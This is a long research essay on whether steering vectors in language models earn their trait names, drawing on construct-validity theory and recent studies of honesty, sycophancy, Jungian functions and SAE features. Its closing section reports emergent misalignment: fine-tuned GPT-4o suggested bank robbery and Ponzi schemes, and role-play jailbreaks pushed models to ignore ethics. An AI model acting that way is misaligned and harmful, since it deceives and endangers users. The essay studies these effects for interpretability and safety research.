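Any measure has to start from some concept, and the first version of that concept may be poor. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used temperature as an example. People first noticed that some objects feel hotter than others, then found that mercury expands more in things that feel hot. Without that link, nobody would have thought of measuring heat with mercury. But observers agreed well about mercury readings, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands. By then people trusted the thermometer over their own skin. Cronbach and Meehl described this as a legitimate way of lifting ourselves by our bootstraps.

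Starting with the word "honest" in a prompt is no worse than starting with the sense of touch when learning to measure temperature. The circularity is harmless as long as later findings can correct the starting point, but vicious if no result could have counted against the label. Whether a study is circular in the bad sense depends on what it claims. Applying the vector and having a judge rate the output can refute the claim that the vector makes the model write text the judge calls honest, but it doesn't test whether the vector is the model's honesty or just a manner that the judge likes.

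Cronbach and Meehl wrote about tests of attributes like anxiety, where no single observation settles how much of the attribute a person has. They called such a postulated attribute a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is named after. They held that we say what a construct is by stating the laws in which it occurs, some of which must lead to observations. They called this system of laws a nomological network.

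In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Someone could conclude that the test measures proneness to anxiety, and a critic could reply that it measures academic ambition. The two interpretations lead to different predictions. If the test measures ambition, the correlation should change when the threat is economic, and scores should correlate with vocational aims. If scores have almost no correlation with vocational aims, social class and the like, ambition is an unlikely explanation. Correlations with other people's ratings of tenseness support the anxiety interpretation.

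A network for honesty might include the predictions that an honest model gives the same account to users who can check it and users who can't, and that it admits mistakes as readily in a few words as in many. A model that only sounds honest could fail both tests. Cronbach and Meehl also warned against treating the standard of comparison as beyond question. They imagined a psychiatrist who rates an easygoing patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. A test that disagreed with this rating wouldn't necessarily be wrong, and neither would a direction that disagrees with a judge model.

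Their remarks on coaching apply almost directly to steering. A test whose scores rise with coaching may well measure intellectual functioning if pupils' schoolwork improves too, but it is a poor measure if only the scores improve. Likewise, a steering vector that raises the honesty score a judge gives a model should also change what the model does when nobody is scoring it for honesty.

Psychologists themselves often fall short of this standard. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few of them have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that as a result nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

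### Steering with a contested theory

If successful steering vindicated a psychological vocabulary, steering should fail for vocabularies that describe people badly. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how trait directions combine, but it also provides a case to check this against. Its vocabulary, which derives from the psychiatrist Carl Jung, has four functions (thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition), each in an introverted and an extraverted form.

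Zai and colleagues call the theory controversial in contemporary psychology and say it lacks the validation that supports the Big Five. Jung didn't develop a personality test, and the eight-function version follows a 2004 work by John Beebe that was theoretical rather than empirical. The best-known test in this tradition, the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, has drawn criticism for sorting people into either-or types and for giving the same person different results at different times. Zai and colleagues took their questionnaire from an open-source software project and ignored 12 questions that leaned toward Myers-Briggs theory.

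Zai and colleagues began with more than 2,100 fictional characters, such as Jay Gatsby. A large Llama model wrote a self-description for each, based on traits people had attributed to the character in an online quiz. Three smaller models then played the characters and filled in the questionnaire, rating statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For each function, the researchers took the 10 highest-scoring and 10 lowest-scoring characters and had the model answer five open-ended questions as each of them. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the direction, then added it to the model's activations while the model filled in the same questionnaire without playing a character.

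Steering changed the scores for all eight functions in all three models. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest scores that steering produced for each function, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Function | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraverted feeling | 52.6 | 19.9 | 23.9 |
| Introverted feeling | 22.0 | 9.6 | 27.8 |
| Extraverted intuition | 48.2 | 15.5 | 49.9 |
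| Introverted intuition | 19.0 | 12.5 | 14.4 |
| Extraverted sensing | 37.2 | 13.9 | 38.4 |
| Introverted sensing | 51.7 | 16.0 | 18.0 |
| Extraverted thinking | 11.6 | 25.0 | 15.0 |
| Introverted thinking | 18.5 | 16.4 | 10.9 |

Zai and colleagues chose the layer and strength for each function to make these gaps as large as possible. Most of the change was a drop below the unsteered score, and no function's score rose by more than 10.8 points.

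The scoring formula helps to explain what such movements could mean. Cronbach and Meehl recommended this kind of check, and cited a mathematical argument that some tests of empathy reflected how the person tested saw people in general. Here, let P be the average answer to statements that count toward a function and N the average answer to those that count against it. The score is then

100 × (w − 1) / 4, where w = 0.7P + 0.3(6 − N)

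A model would score 70 on every function if it answered 5 to everything, 50 if it answered 3, and 30 if it answered 1. Random answers would average 50. The unsteered models scored between 64.1 and 89.5, so a vector that made their answers vaguer, more random or more negative would lower the score for any function. The lowest score in the study was 33.7, above the 30 that a model would get by answering 1 to everything, so a drift toward disagreeing with everything could have produced every fall. Zai and colleagues dropped settings in which the model failed to produce a readable answer sheet more than a fifth of the time, but a readable sheet can still contain indiscriminate answers.

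The rises are better evidence. Llama's score for extraverted feeling went from 81.6 to 92.4, which a tendency to agree with everything can't explain. But in the published sample of the questionnaire, the statements that count toward the two feeling functions are mostly flattering, such as one about making sure that everyone in a group feels included. Those that count against them mention coldness, paranoid thoughts and feeling hollow. The rise could instead come from a direction for describing oneself favorably, which would raise both feeling scores whether or not either function exists. Ruling this out would require checking how the other seven scores changed whenever one function was steered.

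*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models notice concepts that experimenters inject into their activations. It includes a similar control, because the injected vectors might simply have made the model say yes more often. The experimenters injected the same vectors while Claude Opus 4.1 answered unrelated questions to which it would normally say no, and it didn't say yes more often. A steered questionnaire could include unrelated statements to check whether steering simply makes the model agree more often.

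Zai and colleagues also found some geometry that looks Jungian. When they plotted the eight directions in two dimensions, the two thinking directions lay close together, as did the two feeling directions, and the two pairs pointed away from each other. For intuition and sensing, the introverted form pointed away from the extraverted one. This matches Jung's distinction between judging functions (thinking and feeling) and perceiving ones. But the questionnaire may have produced some of this pattern. One statement that counts against introverted feeling describes becoming obsessed with organizing and controlling the external world, which sounds like extraverted thinking. Characters who pick it lose points for introverted feeling, so some opposition between feeling and thinking is built into the scores used to select the characters.

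### What follows if Jungian functions steer too

I think steering can't by itself vindicate the theory that a trait word belongs to. If it could, the result would vindicate Carl Jung's functions, which have little scientific support. One could argue further that steering therefore vindicates nothing, but that seems too strong to me.

The questionnaire describes ordinary tendencies. Some people attend closely to the mood of a room, for example, and fictional characters differ in this too. Psychologists dispute whether such tendencies sort into the eight functions the theory describes.

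A direction can track a way of writing even if the theory behind its name is false. The models learned from text about characters, and warm characters talk differently from cold ones. A model trained on enough horoscopes could presumably be steered to talk like a Scorpio, but this would reflect how horoscopes describe Scorpios and would not be evidence for astrology. The objection is weaker for "honesty", because the word does not depend on an elaborate theory. But it is still unclear whether a direction with that name tracks honesty or the way honest characters talk.

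Zai and colleagues limit their claims accordingly. They say that their results aren't evidence for Jungian theory, and that a higher score shows only that the model reports a function more strongly. No human readers checked whether the steered models seemed more feeling or more intuitive.

Other work gives reasons to doubt that they would. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then compared the scores with how the models behaved when writing reference letters, recommending neighborhoods and giving advice. The scores didn't match the behavior, and for sexism and racism they sometimes suggested the opposite. Reversing the order of the answer options also changed many answers, and Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Zai and colleagues steered, was among the least consistent.

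Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found more mixed results in 11 models. Models' answers to questions about a specific behavior predicted that behavior fairly well within a single conversation, with an average correlation of 0.40 on three of the four tasks. For sycophancy, the correlation collapsed when the questions and the task came in separate conversations. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing even within one conversation. Both studies tested unsteered models. Steering with a vector might change a model's behavior along with its answers, but researchers would have to observe the behavior to find out.

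### Hiding the word and changing the judge

The simplest remedy is to leave the trait word out of the prompt. Zai and colleagues shuffled the statements and never mentioned the theory, so a label couldn't influence the models' answers. The statements still describe the functions, though, so they convey the concept without naming it. Work on emotions goes further by using stories that never name the emotion, and researchers using sparse autoencoders label a feature only after finding it.

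Matching the texts helps with a different problem. For each Big Five trait, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences matched for length, topic and syntax. Such matching would have prevented the mix-up between formality and email, but it removes only the differences that somebody thought of.

Neither precaution changes who grades the result. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, the test prompts don't name the behavior (one just asks the model to book a flight), but the judge's instructions do. Two judge models from different companies agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But when a human rated the responses without seeing the judge's scores, agreement with the judge reached the study's threshold of 0.70 on only 4 of 15 behaviors. This comparison is rough because the only rater was one of the study's authors, who started from ratings drafted by a language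 model. Still, it suggests that two judge models can make the same mistakes, so adding a second one isn't much of a safeguard.

A better test uses outcomes that don't depend on how a judge reads the trait word. When Herbster and colleagues steered impostors in *Among Us*, the rules of the game determined who won. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) used factual questions to test a direction meant to reduce sycophancy. The user asserted a wrong answer in one version of each question and the right answer in the other. A less sycophantic model should reject the wrong answer but still accept the right one.

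The study tested two models and scored each in two ways. In all four cases, steering improved the score when the user was wrong, which is the result a study of sycophancy would normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered the score when the user was right. That pattern fits a direction for contradicting the user at least as well as one for resisting flattery.

The results were different for free-form replies. Three human raters found that steering made DeepSeek-V2-Lite state the correct fact about 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, and no less often when the user was right. The other model, Qwen3-14B, barely changed. Luo and colleagues did not rely on an automatic judge because it matched the human ratings too poorly. So even without an automatic judge, whether "anti-sycophancy" was a good name for the direction depended on the model and the answer format.

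### Random and scrambled contrasts

Researchers often compare a trait direction with random directions of the same size. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), random vectors left a model's score at about 3.22, while a vector for using analogies raised it to 3.94. The experimenters also checked that the vector didn't merely simplify the text. On creative writing prompts, which don't call for analogies, the vector led to more analogies and slightly longer replies.

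This control shows that the result isn't a side effect of disturbing the model, but it does little to support the name. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to nearly everything of interest, including length, tone and obedience, so the mixed arrow (2, 4) would beat random directions as easily as a clean honesty direction would. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) offers a tougher comparison, in which ready-made vectors for playing various roles rivaled a vector built to control sycophancy. If a direction with another name controls sycophancy about as well, the effect is weak evidence for either name.

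Another approach is to scramble the labels. Luo and colleagues took the pairs behind their anti-sycophancy direction and randomly reassigned which member of each pair counted as sycophantic. They did this 320 times and also drew 320 random directions. They adjusted the strength of each direction so that all disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The random directions produced about a quarter of the real direction's effect on average, and none matched it. Four scrambled directions did better than the real one, which was enough for the real one to fail the test.

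The failure is less damaging than it sounds. Suppose every pair differed by exactly the same arrow d. Swapping some pairs turns some copies of d into −d, and the average of the copies still lies along d or −d. Rescaled to full size, every scrambled direction is the original or its reverse, except when the copies cancel exactly. The more consistent the contrast, the less the scrambling changes it. Luo and colleagues measure this with

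A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(|dᵢ|)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the average direction at length 1, and rms is the root mean square, a kind of average. A is close to 1 when the pairs all differ along one line and close to 0 when they have little in common. It came to 0.61 here. About a quarter of the scrambled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the original, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The four that beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, so the original lost only to directions that closely resembled it.

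Made-up concepts avoid this difficulty. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) used them in an audit of 17 models, and required each neuron or direction to be chosen on one set of data and scored on another. In a representative model, single neurons that had seemed highly selective for a concept lost about two thirds of their selectivity on new data, and for several concepts they scored below the made-up concepts. Directions for concepts such as Paris held up much better, so this control distinguishes between candidates, unlike one that nearly all of them pass.

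Researchers could add a control of this kind to the Jungian study by randomly assigning the questionnaire's statements to eight invented functions, then selecting characters, computing directions and steering exactly as before. If scores on the invented functions shifted by similar amounts, the study's shifts of up to 52.6 points would not be evidence for grouping the statements as the theory does.

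### Predictions fixed in advance

Writing down a prediction before running the experiment stops researchers from choosing whichever layer, strength or score turned out best. But the naming is still circular if the prediction is only that a judge looking for honesty will find more of it. The prediction has to be about a case where the proposed name and a rival name imply different results.

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes such a case, a vector built from correct answers minus wrong ones, which would normally be named something like "correctness". Steering with it favored the correct answer when that answer was already likelier, but favored the wrong answer when that one was likelier at the start. The description "whichever answer was already likelier" fits both results, while "correctness" fits only the first. A test where the model usually favors the right answer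 would not have revealed the difference.

Under Cronbach and Meehl's rule, researchers may rename a direction after a failure like this, but they must test the new name on fresh data, because the old data suggested the name and can't also confirm it. Luo and colleagues followed a similar rule. They fixed their criteria before seeing the results, and when they later discovered how closely some of the scrambled directions resembled the real one, they reported it but did not change the failed verdict.

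## What steering proves about a direction

Even when a direction is well named, its role inside the model remains uncertain. Steering gives better evidence of that role than a probe can. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using the example of a model refusing a request. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, they may help cause it. But an earlier layer may have detected something else about the request that separately affects both these activations and the refusal. A probe would predict refusal equally well in either case. Steering can distinguish the two cases because the experimenter changes the activations without changing the request. If the model then refuses more often, the change in the activations must be the cause.

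Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions. Questions about which things occur together need the least evidence, questions about what happens if someone changes something need more, and questions about what would have happened in a particular case need the most. Steering shows what happens when someone changes the activations under the experiment's conditions. It doesn't show that the experimenter has found the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompts.

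So even when steering along a trait direction succeeds, the model may not normally use that direction, and the label may describe only part of what the direction carries, as with the arrow (2, 3). Other directions might have worked just as well.

### Why many directions can have the same effect

Before a model picks its next token, it computes a score for every possible token, called a logit. Write o(h) for the logits that follow from an activation h. If the push v is small, its effect on them is roughly linear:

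o(h + v) ≈ o(h) + J·v

Here J is the Jacobian, a table that gives the change in each logit per unit of change in each entry of the activation. Now let n be any vector for which J·n = 0, meaning that the logits don't respond to it. Then

J·(v + n) = J·v + J·n = J·v

so v and v + n have the same effect. Every multiple of n also satisfies J·n = 0, so a single such vector is enough to give v infinitely many equivalents.

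Suppose activations have two entries and the output depends only on the first, so that J = (1, 0). Adding (2, 0) to the activations changes the output by 1×2 + 0×0 = 2, and adding (2, 5) changes it by 1×2 + 0×5 = 2. The cosine similarity of these two vectors is 4 / (2 × √29) ≈ 0.37. The vectors (2, 5) and (2, −5) also have equal effects, but their cosine similarity is (4 − 25) / 29 ≈ −0.72, so they point in largely opposite directions. An experimenter who found (2, 5) and measured only the output would have no reason to suspect that the 5 was irrelevant.

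*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* makes this argument and concludes that steering results alone can't justify saying that a vector represents a particular concept. A real model has more possible tokens than entries in an activation, so J has more rows than columns, and there may be no n for which J·n is exactly zero. But the output barely responds to most directions. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measured how strongly the next-token probabilities respond to small pushes in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They calculated an effective number of directions, which would be 30 if thirty directions shared all the sensitivity equally. Each model's median was between 23 and 47, about 1 percent of the available dimensions.

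The non-identifiability study's experiments are less convincing than its derivation. For five traits in two models, the experimenters compared the difference of averages with a direction found by principal component analysis of the same texts. The cosine similarities ran from −0.54 to 0.32, yet classifiers gave the two sets of steered outputs similar trait scores, at most about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. But the scores could also be similar because neither vector did much, and trait scores are a coarse measure. When the experimenters added a perpendicular vector of the same length to v, the logits moved by an additional 54 to 105 percent of the distance v alone had moved them. A vector with J·n = 0 wouldn't have moved them at all.

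The study presents this shift as reassuringly small because it was smaller than the gap between steering with v and steering with a random vector. But we should expect a smaller shift, because adding a vector to v keeps v's effect, which is lost when a random vector replaces v. If the two vectors change the logits by equal amounts in perpendicular directions, the ratio of the shift to the gap is 1/√2, or about 0.71, without any special equivalence. For Qwen, one of the two models, the ratios ran from 0.67 to 0.73. In another test, adding a perpendicular vector changed even the trait scores for truthfulness and agreeableness by about 0.7 standard deviations. The study attributes this to noisy classifiers, but noise normally makes a difference look smaller when it is measured in standard deviations. So the vectors were often interchangeable for a rough score but had quite different effects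 on the model.

### How wider tests narrow the choice

The equivalence depends on J, which changes with the activation because the later layers aren't linear. If J is (1, 0) when the model reviews code and (1, 0.2) when it writes a letter, the vector (2, 0) changes the output by 2 in both settings, but (2, 5) changes it by 2 in the first and by 3 in the second. Adding n to a vector makes no difference in either setting only if J·n = 0 for both versions of J, which requires n to be (0, 0). Steering more strongly can also reveal differences between vectors that look equivalent, as can measuring their effects on later tokens or on the layers between the steered one and the output.

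However, tests across many contexts may show that no single direction works in all of them. For 50 concepts, including expressions of trust and geographic locations, Shafran and Geva computed which direction most promoted the concept's characteristic words in each context. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts were nearly perpendicular. They were more alike in later layers, but in most of the models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2. If this holds for traits, an honesty direction found by averaging is a compromise between many directions that each work best in their own context. The finding may apply less well to traits, though, because no list of words marks honesty the way place names mark geography.

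Shafran and Geva also explain why one fixed direction can work in some contexts and fail in others. To a first approximation, the change in the probability of a concept's words is

σ(J·v) × σ(r) × corr(r, J·v)

where r is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all other tokens, σ is a standard deviation, and corr is a correlation, all weighted by how likely each token already is. The product is large only if the output responds to the push, the context leaves room for the concept's words to become likelier, and the push favors those words over others. A weak response to the push cut the effect by 84 percent, and a context with little room cut it by 95 percent. When the push favored other words, the direction could suppress its own concept.

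In one example, the experimenters pushed along a direction for green in the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The output was over three times as sensitive to a push at the end of the prompt as at earlier positions, but a push at the end had a correlation of only 0.14 with the word "green". At the word "green" itself, seven tokens earlier, the correlation was 0.88, and a push had 3.2 times the effect. An experimenter who tried only the last token could have concluded that the direction had little to do with green.

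Whether a direction isolates one concept also depends on the texts used to find it. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a method can recover the shift for each concept, except for the shifts' order and scale. The pairs of texts have to differ in sufficiently varied combinations of concepts, and the method has to account for the difference within each pair using as few shifts as possible. Joshi and colleagues point out that this method can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. The same limit would apply to honesty and length if they always changed together in the texts.

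Separate structures can also have equal effects on the output. If J = (1, 1), the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same effect, though they are perpendicular and have their nonzero values in different entries. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that several independent directions can affect refusal. An experimenter who tried only one of them could have concluded that it was the only refusal direction, so successful steering is weak evidence that a word corresponds to a single structure.

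### How often steering pushes the wrong way

Steering's effect varies from question to question, which benchmark averages don't show. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure this variation, using 40 datasets with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Each question had two answers, one of which showed the trait, and they measured how steering changed the gap between the two answers' logits. On several datasets, steering shifted the model away from the trait answer on almost half of the questions.

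Part of the reason was the answer format. Some vectors worked much better when the trait answer was labeled A and others when it was labeled B, even though Tan and colleagues had randomized the labels. On some datasets, this explained much of the variation. Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. That could mean that the two models represent the same traits in similar ways, or that some datasets have quirks that are easy to exploit in any model.

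Tan and colleagues found that vectors that worked on the original prompts mostly kept working when the instructions changed, though less well on average. They consider this an important test because any smooth function looks linear over a small enough region. A vector's success on prompts like those used to find it is therefore weak evidence that the model has the same direction for the trait across all prompts.

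In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for properties of the activations that predict which traits can be steered reliably. He used 36 of these multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2-7B-Chat. One question, from a dataset on short-sightedness, offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each dataset, he computed a vector from 250 pairs of texts and tested it on 500 other questions.

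One predictor was how well the individual differences agreed, measured by the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. Suppose two pairs differ by (3, 1) and (3, −1). Both differences are about 3.2 long, and their average, (3, 0), is nearly as long. Differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same length, but their average is only (1, 0) because the 3 and −3 cancel out. The individual differences were typically about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones.

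The other predictor was how cleanly the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector:

d' = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average projections of the two groups, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. A large d' means that the gap between the groups is wide compared with the spread within them. Both predictors correlated significantly with the size of the steering effect and with the share of questions that moved the right way. On individual datasets, between 3 and 50 percent of questions moved the wrong way.

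Braun also tried seven styles of prompt for finding the vectors, some with instructions or worked examples. Averaged over all datasets, between 29 and 43 percent of questions moved the wrong way, depending on the style, and no style was clearly the best. Adding instructions or examples made the individual differences agree better but didn't make steering more reliable, even though agreement predicted which datasets would steer well. A likely explanation is that similar instructions in every pair add a shared difference of their own, which may have little to do with the trait, so high agreement doesn't guarantee that the label is right.

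The vectors from different prompt styles had similar average effects, even though their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. A dataset that steered well with one style usually steered well with the others. The effects on individual questions matched much less closely, and for some pairs of styles they were negatively correlated, so vectors with similar average effects can affect different questions.

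Braun concludes that some behaviors don't correspond to a single direction that works everywhere, and that better prompts won't fix this. The finding covers one model from 2023 and single-token answers, but it counts against treating success on average as proof of a general trait. Someone who calls a model honest expects honesty across many situations. If a vector labeled honesty makes half of the answers less honest, it doesn't capture that trait, even if the average score rises.

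### Why the best direction for reading may steer poorly

What makes a direction good for reading a trait can also make it bad for steering. Suppose the first entry of an activation is honesty plus some unrelated variation, and the second entry is that variation alone. Honest replies average (3, 0) and dishonest ones (1, 0), so the difference of averages is (2, 0). If the unrelated variation happens to be 4, a dishonest reply becomes (5, 4) and scores 10 along (2, 0), while an average honest reply scores 6. Reading with (1, −1) avoids this mistake because it subtracts the unrelated variation, giving 3 for every honest reply and 1 for every dishonest one.

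Steering is a different task. If the model's behavior depends on the first entry, adding (2, 0) raises that entry by 2. Scaling (1, −1) to the same length gives about (1.4, −1.4). Adding that raises the first entry by only 1.4 and also changes the second entry, which is unrelated to honesty.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested for this gap with a family of directions:

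w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference of averages, Σ describes how the activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A small λ corrects strongly for that variation, as (1, −1) does in the example, and a very large λ gives back the difference of averages. They tested 13 values of λ, and Δμ itself, in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To compare the directions' effects fairly, they set the strength of each one so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

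For truthfulness and sentiment, the best directions for reading ranked a positive example above a negative one 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 percent for the difference of averages. But the directions that steered best were closer to the difference of averages. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison across ten layers, this held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best direction for reading steered only 21 to 64 percent as strongly as the difference of averages. For sentiment, it steered about as well, and a direction between the two steered better than either, though most of that advantage disappeared when they used the same kind of texts for reading and steering.

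Shafran and Geva trained probes that could use only the directions to which the output is most sensitive. This improved steering by 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model, while typical accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. Ordinary probes evidently rely partly on information that has little effect on the output.

The gap between reading and steering can be much wider. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a study of medical triage in which a model's activations distinguished hazardous cases with an AUROC of 0.98, but four kinds of intervention failed to use that information. Zou and colleagues had found the same problem with utility, and other researchers have since found it with some truth directions and with Big Five directions. So poor steering doesn't prove that a direction lacks the content its label names.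 And if one vector reads honesty and another steers it, the two results aren't evidence about a single honesty direction, even if both vectors came from the same prompts.

### Activations that no prompt would produce

Steering can also get the expected answer by a route that the model never normally takes. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how with a tiny network that sorts activations into classes A and B. Each activation has four entries, x₁ to x₄, which feed three units:

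- Unit 1 computes 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5.
- Unit 2 computes x₂ − 0.5.
- Unit 3 computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄.

A unit outputs 0 if its result is negative, and the network answers A if the outputs add up to more than 0. The average A activation minus the average B activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The table shows the result of adding this vector to the B activations.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
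| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Steered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Steered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering turns both B answers into A, but in one case the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural activation. Someone who checked only the answers would wrongly think they had found how the network normally produces A. Moving the steered activation in that case to the nearest point between the two natural A activations switches unit 3 off, and the network answers B again, even though that point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the exact average of the two A activations.

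Leaving the normal range isn't always a problem. If the only abnormal part of an activation is one that later layers ignore, like the 5 in (2, 5), it doesn't affect the output. But later layers may ignore it only in the contexts tested. Grant and colleagues extend their network so that the same steered activation gives A in one context and a third answer, C, in another, where natural activations would not produce C.

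In real models, they found that adding a difference of averages moved activations away from their natural distribution, as did two more elaborate methods. The risk grows with the strength of the push, and *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often has to be about as long as the activation, or longer. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) describes the results of AxBench, a benchmark covering thousands of concepts. Stronger steering put more of the concept into the text but made the text steadily less fluent and less faithful to the user's instructions. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than the steering methods in the benchmark.

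The direction of a steering push matters as well as its strength. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studied questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. If the activations for the seven days lie around a ring, a straight push from Monday to Friday cuts across the middle, where no day lies. The experimenters fitted a curved surface to the natural activations and steered along it. The outputs along the way were closer to the unsteered model's outputs than those from straight-line steering.

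Researchers can check for such problems. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studied how a Gemma 3 model arrives at the confidence it states in its answers. The interventions left activations with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and between 0.91 and 1.10 times their length, about as much as activations normally vary between questions. As a control, the experimenters also intervened at the neighboring token. In one experiment, replacing the activation at the chosen token recovered 24.3 percent of the confidence signal, while replacing the one at its neighbor recovered none. Both interventions disturbed the activations about equally, so general disruption can't explain the difference.

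The same two checks would strengthen most steering studies of traits, but they don't show that a model relies on the direction when nobody intervenes. To test that, researchers still have to disable the direction in an unsteered model. If the model stops answering honestly, it probably needed something along that direction. If it keeps answering honestly, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may normally use both the direction and a second structure that is enough on its own.

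## Features found first and named afterwards

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from activations without trait labels. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible on average, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, z is the list of feature values, and ‖z‖₁ is their sum. λ sets the weight on that sum. A popular variant called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the k largest feature values for each token. Neither version refers to honesty or any other trait.

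An SAE can still learn a mixed direction. Suppose again that activations have one entry for honesty and one for length, and that honest replies differ from dishonest ones by (2, 3). With separate features for honesty and length, each of length 1, the SAE needs values of 2 and 3 to rebuild the difference, for a total of 5. A single feature along the mixed arrow rebuilds it equally well with one value of √13, or about 3.6. If honesty and length always rise together, training favors the mixed feature because its total is smaller. But the mixed feature can't rebuild a long lie or a short honest answer, so training on plenty of both pushes the SAE toward separate features. SAEs usually learn from far more varied text than a set of contrasting prompts.

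This weakens the charge of circularity, because researchers no longer use the trait word to choose the texts that produce the direction. It doesn't remove the charge, because someone still decides which of the many features to examine and what to call them.

### OpenAI's toxic persona feature

The best-known case comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI paper by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025). It studies emergent misalignment, a surprising effect of fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. Jan Betley and colleagues had given the effect its name after finding that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code.

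Wang and colleagues generated 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer and tested them on 44 prompts that might bring out bad behavior. A grading model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the correct answers didn't. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

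Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, another OpenAI model. The model wrote its own answers and received only a score, which was higher for wrong advice. It had no villainous answers to copy, which suggests that training drew on something already in the model.

To look for it, the researchers used a TopK SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base version, before chat training. They recorded how active each feature was on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by their average increase across nine misaligned models. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10 percent of answers incoherent. The feature they named "toxic persona" ranked tenth by increase in activity but had the strongest steering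 effect.

The name is based mainly on the texts that activate the feature most. In web documents, these are usually toxic speech by morally questionable characters. In chat logs, the feature is highly active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially ones that ask the model to play a role, such as a career counselor who ignores ethics and the law. Steering with the feature also made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character.

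The published web examples could support a name other than "toxic persona". In one, two captured airmen laugh about their wartime attacks. Another is a mock-boastful piece about Texas, and the third is a news report on awards for sexist remarks. "Callous remarks, whoever makes them" would describe these about as well. The role-playing jailbreaks are better evidence for a persona.

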